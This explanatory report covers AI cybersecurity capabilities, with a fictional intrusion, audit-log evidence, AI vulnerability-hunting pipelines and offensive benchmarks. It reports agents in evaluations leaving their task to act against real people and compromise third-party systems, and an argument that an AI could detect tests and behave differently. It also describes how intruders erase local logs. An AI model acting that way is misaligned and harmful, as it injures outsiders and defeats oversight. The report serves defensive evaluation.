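# Cybersecurity capabilities of advanced AI systems: offence, defence and the erasure of audit records

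## Background on vulnerabilities, audit records and AI agents

An AI system's cybersecurity capabilities are its abilities to find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and carry out an intrusion from start to finish, and also to repair software and catch intruders. They matter to the law as well as to security staff. A company can respond to a break-in, and a court can punish one, only if somebody notices it, finds out who did it and can prove it. Penalties deter few people if they are rarely imposed. Detecting, tracing and proving a break-in all depend heavily on records that computers write automatically. An AI system that hacks well could make all three harder, because it can make its activity resemble ordinary use, act through strangers' computers and, once it controls a machine, change the records on it.

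### An invented intrusion

Harrow is a fictional freight company with a few hundred employees. A man wants to sell its customer contracts to a competitor, so he rents a server abroad and connects an AI model to it. His only instruction to the model is to get the contracts.

Harrow's customers send it documents through a server that anyone on the internet can reach. The server's software contains a programming mistake that makes it mishandle requests malformed in a certain way. This mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. It is also a zero-day, because the software's maker does not yet know of it, so no fix exists. The US standards agency NIST similarly defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability. To use the flaw, the AI system has to write an exploit, which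 is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Here the exploit achieves remote code execution, so Harrow's server starts to run the intruder's instructions, although the intruder has no account on it and is in another country.

The AI system gains little access at first, because the document software runs with narrow rights and can open little beyond its own folder. But the server's operating system also has a flaw. Its maker published a fix two months ago, and Harrow has not installed it. Patch delay is the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and the installation of its fix on affected systems, and Harrow's is still growing. The AI system uses the flaw to give itself an administrator's rights, which is called privilege escalation. It can now read every file on the server, including one that holds a technician's password for Harrow's cloud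 storage in plain text. It logs in to the storage service as the technician and copies the contracts straight to the rented server.

The whole sequence is an attack chain, a series of steps, often using several vulnerabilities, that leads from first access to the attacker's goal. The password is the least ingenious step and perhaps the most realistic. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

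### Agents, sandboxes and safeguards

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take many actions in a row on a computer. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This loop can go on for hours without anyone watching. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, in this case the man who wants Harrow's contracts. The transcript consists of the instructions the agent received, the actions it took and the results its tools returned.

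Developers and governments want to know how far an agent could get, but they cannot test it on a real company, so they use a sandbox, an environment cut off from outside systems. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes two common designs. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the agent works on a self-contained security puzzle. In a cyber range, a simulated network of computers for practising or testing attacks and defences, the agent must plan across many machines.

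The isolation can fail, or testers can loosen it on purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a cyber test so that they would have a real attacker's tools. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened internet access and began to monitor runs live before it resumed most of the work.

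Safeguards are the refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring that a developer applies to stop harmful use of a model. Testers often switch them off because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done, which the developer needs to know to decide which safeguards the model requires. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing a model before any safety measures are added, to find its maximum capability; after they are added, to see how much they reduce it; and again as close to release as possible.

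Safeguards also fail some of the time. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still let through about one in twelve. Developers cannot enforce safeguards at all on open-weight models, whose parameters are public, because anyone can run and modify them outside the developer's control. A test without safeguards therefore approximates what a determined misuser could obtain, but overstates what an ordinary customer of a hosted model gets.

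### What an audit record contains

An audit record, or log, is an automatic record of events on a system, kept so that people can check them later. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) describes a log as a collection of entries, each with information about one event, and an event as an "observable occurrence" in a computing asset. A US federal security control, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires audit records to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things associated with it.

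The entry for the login to Harrow's cloud storage would meet that standard. It would show that the technician's account logged in successfully to the storage service from an address abroad at 02:14 on a Tuesday. Every field would be accurate, but the entry would point to the wrong person. Attribution means establishing which machine, model, operator and legal person are behind an act, and an account name is only a starting point. Another federal control, in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* (FedRAMP is the US government's approval programme for cloud services), is much stricter. It requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. An AI agent is such a process, but if it logs in with a stolen password, the evidence will point to the wrong individual.

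Log entries are more useful when they contain more detail. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain and several other countries, recommends recording the time to the millisecond, a device identifier, source and destination addresses and, where appropriate, the command that ran.

Software usually checks audit records first. A central system compares new entries with a baseline of normal behaviour and alerts staff to anomalies, such as a login at a strange hour, a user who appears in two distant places at once, or the unexpected clearing of a log. Security analysts then judge whether the alert is real. After an incident, responders use old entries to work out how the intruder got in and how far the damage extends. Auditors and internal investigators use the same records to check whether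 people followed the rules. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. Many systems overwrite their oldest entries when storage runs out, so evidence can disappear before anyone looks for it, even if nobody deliberately erases it.

### The records the intrusion leaves

The theft from Harrow would leave traces in four places, provided that each holder had switched on the relevant logging.

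| Place | Records of the intrusion | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked machine | The malformed request; an unfamiliar program starting under the document software's account; the change to administrator's rights; the opening of the file with the password | Harrow, on the server itself, and elsewhere only if Harrow forwards copies |
| The network | Connections between the rented server and Harrow's document server, with times, addresses and amounts of data | Harrow, on its firewalls and routers |
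| The cloud provider | The login as the technician from an unfamiliar address; each listing and download of the contracts | The provider and, as its customer, Harrow |
| The AI developer | The principal's account; his instruction; the transcript of the agent's commands and their results | The developer, if the model runs on its computers |

Only the cloud provider's records and the transcript show the copying of the contracts, because the files never passed through Harrow's network. To connect the theft with the break-in, an investigator would have to notice that the same foreign address appears in the network records and, a little later, in the cloud login. That comparison works only if the two systems' clocks agree, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners urge organisations to use one trustworthy time source across all systems.

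The records also differ in how easily an intruder could tamper with them. Someone with administrator rights on the document server also controls its logs, and the agencies note that some intruders modify or delete local logs to avoid detection. The agencies recommend sending copies to a separate, better-protected part of the network. Someone who controls only the document server cannot alter or delete the cloud provider's records or the developer's transcript.

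The transcript would be the most revealing record, since it contains the order to steal. AI developers do look at such material. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories", meaning complete runs of the agent, including the model's written reasoning. But Harrow would see only a foreign address and could not tell from it which developer to ask. If the principal had run an open-weight model on his rented server, no developer would have a transcript, and any copy would be on a machine he controlled.

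### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

If Harrow's own engineer had pointed the same agent at the document server a week earlier, the agent would have found the same mistake with the same search, and the engineer would have reported it to the software's maker. Even the exploit would have been useful, as proof that the flaw was real and urgent. The Frontier Model Forum calls the use of language models for cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason.

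An AI developer cannot block every security question without denying help to defenders, so whether to answer depends partly on who is asking. OpenAI, for example, refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk.

An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the exploit works, but a defender is safe only after someone has written a fix and installed it. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used internet software, went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years until 2014 and left an estimated half a million secure servers open to theft. DARPA (2016), the research agency of the US Defense Department, cited Heartbleed along with an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before anyone finds and patches them.

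### Early history

DARPA wanted machines to shorten that interval. It launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, and one hundred teams entered (Bruce Schneier, *Robot Hacking Games*, 2022). Seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. For most of a day they defended custom software that nobody had analysed before, patching their own copies and attacking their rivals'. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. In *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), programme manager Mike Walker called the event "clear proof of principle" that cyber defence at machine speed was possible.

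The organisers of DEF CON, a large hacker convention, then invited Mayhem to compete against human teams. Walker told DARPA's press office that any finish except last place would be shocking, and Mayhem came last. It scored 72,047, against 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners, according to slides from a talk at ISSISP, a security summer school. According to the same slides, the machines in the Challenge could find and patch critical flaws in under five minutes but missed many others.

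None of the 2016 systems used modern machine learning. Schneier guessed at the time that AI would need about a decade to beat human teams routinely, and by 2022 he did not know whether that guess was on track. DARPA had not repeated the contest. China had held at least seven of its own since 2017, increasingly hosted by the People's Liberation Army, but few details had reached the West.

Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, argued that AI systems would find loopholes in tax codes and financial rules as well as in software, and would exploit them at a speed, scale and scope that institutions built around human hackers could not match. He did not assume malice. His example was Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them, a fraud that went unnoticed for years. An AI system with the goal of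 maximising performance and passing the test might find the same trick without knowing that it was cheating, and its owners might never find out.

Schneier also argued in the essay that an AI system needs formal rules, a defined goal and feedback on its progress before it can discover a new hack. Tax law only partly meets these conditions, but a computer network meets them rather well, because a command either works or fails and the agent sees the result at once. Schneier expected defenders to gain more in the long run because they could fix software before releasing it, but he thought the transition would be dangerous while so many old systems remained in use.

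By 2025, Schneier had grown more worried. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents could shift the balance entirely in attackers' favour unless new forms of AI-assisted defence appeared. By then, DARPA had held another competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing.

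The decade that Schneier had allowed ended in 2026. That December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, without human help and by routes that no one had planted. In tests that the security firm Irregular describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra could not breach fully hardened targets, although it consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in other targets.

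## How AI systems find and exploit vulnerabilities

An AI agent that hunts for vulnerabilities goes through much the same stages as a human researcher. It chooses a part of the program to examine, forms a hypothesis about a flaw there and runs the program to test it. If the hypothesis holds, the agent works out whether an intruder could use the flaw and tries to build an exploit. If one flaw does not give enough access, the agent looks for others to combine with it.

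OpenAI carried out most of these stages at a very large scale when it searched the Linux kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It divides memory among running programs and enforces the rules about who may read or change what. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated pipeline of agents that looked for local privilege escalation flaws, like the one the intruder at Harrow, the fictional freight company, used after breaking into the document server.

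### Choosing where to look

The search starts with the program's code, and there is usually far more of it than needs auditing. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Many of those lines never handle anything that an outsider can influence. In the search that Leong (2026) describes in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, scout agents therefore went through the code first and picked out the places most worth auditing.

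The result is a list of places in the code to read closely. Code is usually listed because it receives data from people the system has no reason to trust and a mistake in it would have serious consequences. In Harrow's document server, the code that reads incoming requests would rank high, and the code that formats dates on the upload page low.

AI systems can also use known vulnerabilities to find new ones. Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI on open-source software, built a system that extracts the pattern behind each published vulnerability and searches other programs for it. The firm found AI models especially effective at this, and the searches turned up many more flaws.

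No automatic test can check whether the scouts chose well. A bad choice wastes effort later, and a place they skip may contain a flaw that goes unnoticed. The security firm Hacktron let Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, pick which publicly known flaws in the Chrome browser would be easiest to exploit. So many of its choices were dead ends that the firm's researcher eventually chose the flaw himself.

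### Forming a hypothesis

In OpenAI's pipeline, analyst agents flagged suspicious logic in the places that the scouts had picked. A useful hypothesis specifies an assumption in the code, an input that would break it, and a route by which an outsider could deliver that input. Lair (2026) writes in *From AI Agents to RCE* that a human researcher reads thousands of lines to reach "the moment of suspicion", such as noticing that a program validates a length in one place but not in another.

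Programmers have used automatic tools to find vulnerabilities for decades. A static analyser reads code without running it and flags every passage that matches a suspicious pattern. A fuzzer runs the program on enormous numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones crash it. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek compares these tools with AI agents (InfoQ, 2026). In his view, static analysers produce large numbers of hypothetical flaws that people must sort through at great expense, and fuzzers produce crashes without context, which can remain unresolved for months. An AI agent forms a hypothesis, takes steps to confirm it, assigns a confidence level and describes the path from the input to the flaw.

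AI models that read code can find flaws that older tools miss. Tom's Hardware describes one that an Anthropic model found in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to handle video and audio. The flaw was 16 years old, and according to Anthropic, automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. This can happen because a faulty line often does harm only if the program holds particular values when that line runs. A fuzzer has to reach those values by chance, whereas a model that reads the code can work backwards from the line to find them.

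AI models can sometimes find vulnerabilities just by reading code. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes the discovery of a zero-day in the Linux kernel by giving code to OpenAI's o3 model, without tools or a surrounding system of agents.

Many hypotheses are wrong, however. OpenAI acknowledges in *Patch the Planet* that frontier models "produce a high volume of false positives". In a typical false positive, a model reports a flaw because a function does not check its input, although another part of the program has already checked it. The Trail of Bits system passes each candidate to judging agents, which try to reject false positives and duplicates before a human engineer looks at the rest. But the judging agents also only read the code, so they can make the same mistake as the agent that reported the flaw.

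Comparing two programs that implement the same communication standard gives firmer evidence. They should usually respond alike to the same input, and if they don't, one of them may contain a mistake. The hard part has always been writing the code that connects each program to a common test. Trail of Bits had a model write this code and got results in days that used to take weeks or months.

### Confirming the flaw by running the program

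Running a program can often show whether a suspected flaw is real when reading the code cannot. If all goes well, the system finds an input that reliably triggers the flaw. OpenAI's triage agents worked in isolated virtual machines, simulated computers that an agent can crash and restart without harming anything. Leong reports that the system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities, so the figure excludes flaws that were only suspected.

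To check the outcome of such a test automatically, programmers can build a version of the program that stops and reports an error as soon as it touches memory it should not, and other software can read the report. AI has also shortened the preparation. Trail of Bits engineers used an OpenAI model to build a complete fuzzing laboratory in less than a day, a job they would normally expect to take at least several weeks.

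A flaw that can be triggered in a test may still be useless to an intruder. Researchers often use a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and lets them change its internal values. An agent with a debugger can make the program run a faulty line that no real input would reach, perhaps because an earlier check rejects the input or because only an administrator can switch the feature on. John McIntosh, who used AI agents to look for Windows flaws, warns in a heading that "Reachable in the Debugger Isn't Enough" (McIntosh (2026), in *To the Frontier and Back Again*). A safer test starts from the intruder's position, with an ordinary account or from across the network, on software set up as customers use it.

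A negative result is harder to interpret, because the hypothesis may be false or the agent may have set up the wrong conditions. In the second case, the pipeline discards a real flaw.

### Judging the flaw and building the exploit

Some confirmed flaws only make a program crash. Others let an intruder read secret data or take control of the program by changing its memory. At this stage the agent has a flaw it can trigger and must work out how much control the flaw offers. A model can easily overestimate or underestimate this. The best check is to build the exploit, so in practice assessing the flaw overlaps with exploiting it.

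For local privilege escalation, software runs a simple final check of whether an exploit that starts under an ordinary account ends with administrator rights. OpenAI's exploit agents also had to deal with modern kernel defences. One randomises the kernel's position in memory so that an intruder cannot predict where anything is, and another stops the kernel from running code that belongs to ordinary programs. The agents succeeded with 948 of the 1,724 flaws, or 55%. At least ten of their techniques were previously unknown, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

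Some of the other 776 flaws may be useless to an intruder, but others may be exploitable with more skill or more attempts than the agents had. In the earlier search that *Patch the Planet* describes, a weaker model flagged hundreds of possible issues in the Linux kernel and produced only 24 privilege escalation exploits. Dismissing the rest as harmless in June would probably have been wrong in many cases.

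For a time, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic reported in the spring of 2026 that its Opus 4.6 model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with its next model, Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits.

Models can also build exploits from published security fixes, because a fix shows where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for Firefox, and the model built working exploits for eight of them without human help. From 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, it built eight complete exploits that take an ordinary account to full control, without access to the source code. This work used to require scarce experts who could work out what a program does from its compiled form, and Anthropic writes that this bottleneck "has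 largely fallen away". An intruder would still have to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but Harrow's two-month-old unpatched flaw would have been an obvious target.

Developing an exploit with AI could still be laborious. Claude Opus went through 27 failed approaches over 22 sessions before Hacktron had a working Chrome exploit, and the researcher had to steer it constantly. The model could not exploit one flaw that the researcher knew how to exploit, and neither of them could exploit another.

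### Joining several flaws

Makers of important software assume that some flaws will remain, so they confine each part of a program. A browser, for example, runs a web page's code in a sandbox, a process with very few rights. An intruder who takes over that process still cannot open the user's files and needs another flaw to escape the sandbox.

The agent builds a chain from a set of flaws and a description of what each one requires and provides. It looks for a sequence in which each step provides what the next one requires. Software can test every link separately and then run the whole sequence. Models fail when a single link is missing, since three working steps out of four may give the intruder nothing. Unreliability also compounds across steps. If each of four steps independently works 80% of the time, the whole chain works only 41% of the time.

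Lair, of the French security firm Quarkslab, applied agents in a similar series of stages to FreeRDP, a program for controlling one computer from another. The agents found flaws that could be chained into remote code execution, although a human researcher guided the process and validated the findings.

### Why automatic checking rewards a large search

If an agent has probability *p* of finding and proving a real flaw in one run, its chance of at least one success in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 1%, a single run is hardly worth paying for, but 300 runs have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The runs can happen in parallel, so with enough computers, 300 take about as long as one.

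Without an automatic check, most of this advantage would disappear. If each of the 300 runs produced ten suspected vulnerabilities, an engineer would receive 3,000 reports, of which about three would be real. At an hour per report, reading them would take more than a year and a half of full-time work. If virtual machines can test the suspected vulnerabilities first, the engineer sees only the few that pass. A wrong guess then wastes only a little computing time, so a model can be useful even if nearly all its guesses are wrong.

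This calculation somewhat overstates how well the method works. Runs of the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so they are not independent, and later runs mostly find flaws that earlier ones already found. The check also covers only what someone has specified. It can easily detect that an ordinary account has gained administrator rights. But if Harrow's server showed one customer another customer's contracts, nothing would crash, and an automatic test would detect the error only if someone had specified who may see which contract.

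Human review is still necessary for many types of flaw. Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every finding before sending it to the software's maintainers. They reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates and reassessed how serious each flaw was.

### What the Linux search cost

OpenAI puts the API cost of its Linux run at $1.2 million. An API lets other programs use a model, and the developer charges for the amount of text that passes through it. The total works out to about $1,266 for each of the 948 exploited flaws. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives roughly $1,280 per flaw, which would correspond to an unrounded total of about $1.21 million.

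The average includes the cost of the run's failures, among them the 776 flaws that the agents reproduced but did not exploit. It also includes the cost of producing patches, which an attacker would not need. However, an API cost covers only the use of the model, not its training, the engineers who designed the pipeline or the people who review the patches. It presumably also excludes the computers that ran the virtual machines and any earlier trial runs. An attacker also could not simply have bought access to the model at this price, since Kovacs describes it as unreleased.

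The average is a poor guide to the price of a single exploit, because the scouts have to survey the code before anyone finds the first flaw, and some flaws take far more work than others. But an intruder can stop after finding one exploit that works.

A third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. If that share applies to the 948, about 632 flaws were new to the public, and the cost per new flaw rises to about $1,900. A flaw under open discussion is hardly a zero-day, and the maker may already be working on a fix, but it can still be useful to an intruder while machines remain unpatched.

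The number of privilege escalation exploits for the Linux kernel rose from 24 in June to 948 less than five months later, an almost fortyfold increase that would be remarkable even at several times this price. The model had improved in the meantime, but the two searches may also have differed in their budgets and in how the agents worked together, so the increase cannot be attributed to the model alone. OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, while Lair argues that the advantage comes from the system people build around the model. The Linux results are compatible with both views.

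### Anthropic's five attack chains

OpenAI's exploits all required the intruder to already have an account on the machine. A week earlier, Anthropic had published five attacks, most of which started without that access. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes an unreleased research model's work on some of the world's most widely used software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) lists what each attack achieves and requires. Ticong's *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (2026) adds that one target, an Android phone, was a locked Pixel 9.

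| Target | Effect | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Runs the attacker's code on the computer, outside the browser's sandbox | The user opens a malicious web page |
| Safari | Reads data from other sites where the user is signed in, such as email or a bank account | The user visits a malicious web page |
| Android | Copies photos and other data from a locked phone | Physical possession of the phone |
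| Windows | Crashes a server from across the network, and can keep it down by repetition | A server that accepts a particular web protocol |
| Linux | Runs commands with an administrator's rights, without a login or any action by a user | A server that accepts a particular type of network connection |

In the Chrome attack, the clearest case of chaining, the model combined four flaws, each of which made it possible to exploit the next. In a demonstration, loading a web page on an ordinary Mac opened the calculator within seconds, with no further clicks. Opening the calculator is a conventional, harmless way to prove that an attacker could have started any program. The Hacker News notes that, according to Anthropic, only a few specialist teams could do such work before.

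The five attacks came from a larger search. By version 156 of Chrome, Google had fixed 62 flaws that Anthropic reported, all rated high or critical. Thirteen of them were ways out of the browser's sandbox. Anthropic also reported the flaws behind all five attacks to the makers, who had fixed them before it published anything.

For all five attacks, Anthropic describes the human contribution as "initial prompting" with "little human involvement". The Hacker News notes that the company does not say what people did at each step. Google's release notes credit some of the Chrome flaws to "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude". This shows that a named person took part, but not how much of the work each did.

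### How the two efforts compare

The Linux run is better evidence of autonomy than Anthropic's five successes. People designed the pipeline beforehand and review its patches afterwards, but they could hardly have steered the agents through 948 separate exploits in one run. They could much more easily have helped with five, and Anthropic may have chosen those five from a larger number of attempts because they were impressive. Anthropic's model may well have needed no more help than OpenAI's, but its account gives less reason to be sure.

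Anthropic's targets were harder in some respects. Web pages are an obvious way to attack people, so browser makers put several barriers between a page and the rest of the computer, and the Chrome chain got through all of them. Anthropic's Linux attack required no account, whereas all 948 of OpenAI's exploits required one. The Windows attack was more limited, because it could shut down a server but not take it over. An intruder could combine a remote exploit with a local one, as the intruder at Harrow did.

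Both companies ran their tests in laboratories. The software had its normal built-in defences, but there were no security staff to notice repeated crashes or disconnect a machine during an attack. An agent in a virtual machine can fail repeatedly without consequence. On Harrow's real server, a few failures might set off an alarm, although an intruder with a copy of the same software could work through most of the failed attempts on that copy first.

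Models other than the unreleased ones from two large companies can also find and exploit vulnerabilities. McIntosh gave frontier models Windows software that had no public fix, with only a goal and an empty folder, and they found a confirmed zero-day in 76 minutes with some human help. He then repeated the search with open-weight models on his own computers. GLM, a Chinese model, found the vulnerability without help, while most of the others needed a little help. Most of the open-weight models also built a working demonstration of the attack. McIntosh found that they needed somewhat more help than the frontier models but "a lot less convincing" to do the work.

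## How offensive skill is tested, and the results

A working exploit proves that a model can build one, but failed attempts usually go unreported, so the success rate is unknown. To estimate it, testers give several models the same tasks under the same conditions and count how many each completes. The results depend heavily on the tasks. In 2026, Mythos Preview solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks in one test and completed another test from start to finish.

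### Four kinds of test

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. Each puzzle is a small program with a deliberate flaw and a string of characters, the flag, hidden behind it. An agent that submits the right string has almost certainly exploited the flaw, so software can mark the answer. Puzzles isolate single skills, such as reading compiled code, and they always have a solution. They leave out much of what makes an intrusion hard, including the size of real software and the need to move from one machine to the next.

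Other tests use known vulnerabilities in real software. The agent receives the software and a description of the flaw, and has to write the exploit. This measures exploitation separately from discovery, but the flaws are often public, so a model may have read about them during training.

A cyber range tests whether an agent can sustain a long operation. The intruder at Harrow had to notice a password on one machine and realise that it opened a storage service elsewhere, and a range contains many problems of that kind. However, its designers usually plant the flaws and know that a route exists, and they rarely include security staff.

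In the most realistic tests, an agent attacks a current product, such as a fully updated phone, with no planted flaws. If the agent succeeds, it could probably have attacked people who own the product in the same way. A failure is harder to interpret, since the product may have had no flaw that anyone could exploit in the time allowed. Manufacturers also keep fixing flaws in their products, so results from different months are hard to compare.

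### Time horizons

Capture-the-flag puzzles have become too easy for the leading models. OpenAI retired its internal collection for this reason, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Britain's AISI has a suite with harder tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on the suite's expert level of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

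A pass rate depends on how many easy tasks the suite contains. A time horizon avoids some of this dependence by expressing difficulty in human working time. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Testers first time human experts on each task or estimate how long an expert would need. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve to the results, typically of this form:

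*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's speed, so the model may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert four hours.

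Some testers require a higher success rate. The same formula gives an 80% chance of success when *t* = *h* × 0.25<sup>1/β</sup>. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to an hour.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI used the 80% standard and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

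The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which the firm Lyptus Research, working with ten professional security experts, found a similar rate. The horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models had a horizon of about three hours at 50% reliability. The agreement between the two groups makes the rapid growth more credible, although neither doubling time is precise.

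Even AISI's latest estimate of 4.7 months is probably out of date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the trend, and AISI did not know whether they marked a new, faster one. The Decoder reports that the two models had saturated the test suite, which makes their horizons very uncertain. If a model solves nearly every task, its success rate stays above the required level even on the longest tasks, so its horizon lies somewhere beyond them.

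### Exploiting known flaws

A benchmark with real software takes longer to saturate. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 from ordinary programs, 193 from the Linux kernel and 185 from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each vulnerability, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It then has two hours to write an exploit that runs code without authorisation and retrieves a hidden flag.

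To check how the agent had obtained the flag, the researchers had other AI agents read each successful transcript and decide whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Human experts also judged a sample of 58 transcripts. One AI judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56.

The table gives the results for the four most successful models, with safeguards disabled. The first three columns are from runs with standard defences switched off. For the last column, the researchers switched the defences on and had the agents retry the tasks they had solved.

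| Model | Flags captured by any route | Solved through the assigned flaw | Of those, in the Linux kernel | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Many flags did not count as successes because the agent had used a flaw other than the one assigned. Usually it had come across a more useful flaw near the assigned one. In a few cases, it judged the assigned flaw useless and searched the program for another. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags through unassigned flaws and GPT-5.5 captured 90, so the official score leaves out considerable ability that an intruder would value.

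With standard defences turned on, Mythos Preview succeeded in only 29% of the cases it had solved without them, and GPT-5.5 in 18%. Wang and colleagues describe how GPT-5.4, with the defences off, started from a V8 flaw that caused only a harmless error in the ordinary version of the program and worked up to full control in increasingly powerful steps. It could no longer do so with the defences back on.

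The models differed most on the kernel tasks. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved more than one. These tasks are hard because programs share the kernel's memory, which makes its layout difficult to predict, and because many kernel flaws depend on split-second timing that an attacker cannot fully control.

GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $260 per success once failures are included. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel later in the year cost roughly five times as much per exploit, but its agents also had to find the flaws and get past modern kernel defences.

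By September 2026, scores had more than doubled, from Mythos Preview's 17.5% (157 successes) in May to 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% for a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. However, OpenAI had removed the time limit and used a revised set of 869 tasks, so some of the increase may come from the new conditions. Astra's twelve-point lead over Sol is better evidence of progress, because OpenAI tested both in the same way.

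The revised version also keeps agents offline throughout, which leaves them fewer ways to escape the test. Escape is a serious concern because agents in an earlier ExploitGym run compromised a third party's systems.

### Cyber ranges

AISI built two ranges to test how far agents could get through a whole operation. One simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, and the newest, Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8.

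The best single run reached step 22 of 32. AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The remaining ten would take an expert about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 for the earlier ones, so counting steps overstates the agent's progress. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

Performance also rose log-linearly with the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same number of steps. For example, a model that completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 15 with 100 million would need a billion to complete 20. AISI saw gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs no technical skill to increase the token budget, although each further step takes more tokens than the last.

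Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the corporate attack. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch. No model had completed the industrial attack at that point, but The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview later did. The Decoder also puts the human time for the corporate range at about 20 hours. AISI's earlier figure was 14, so estimates of human time are rather uncertain.

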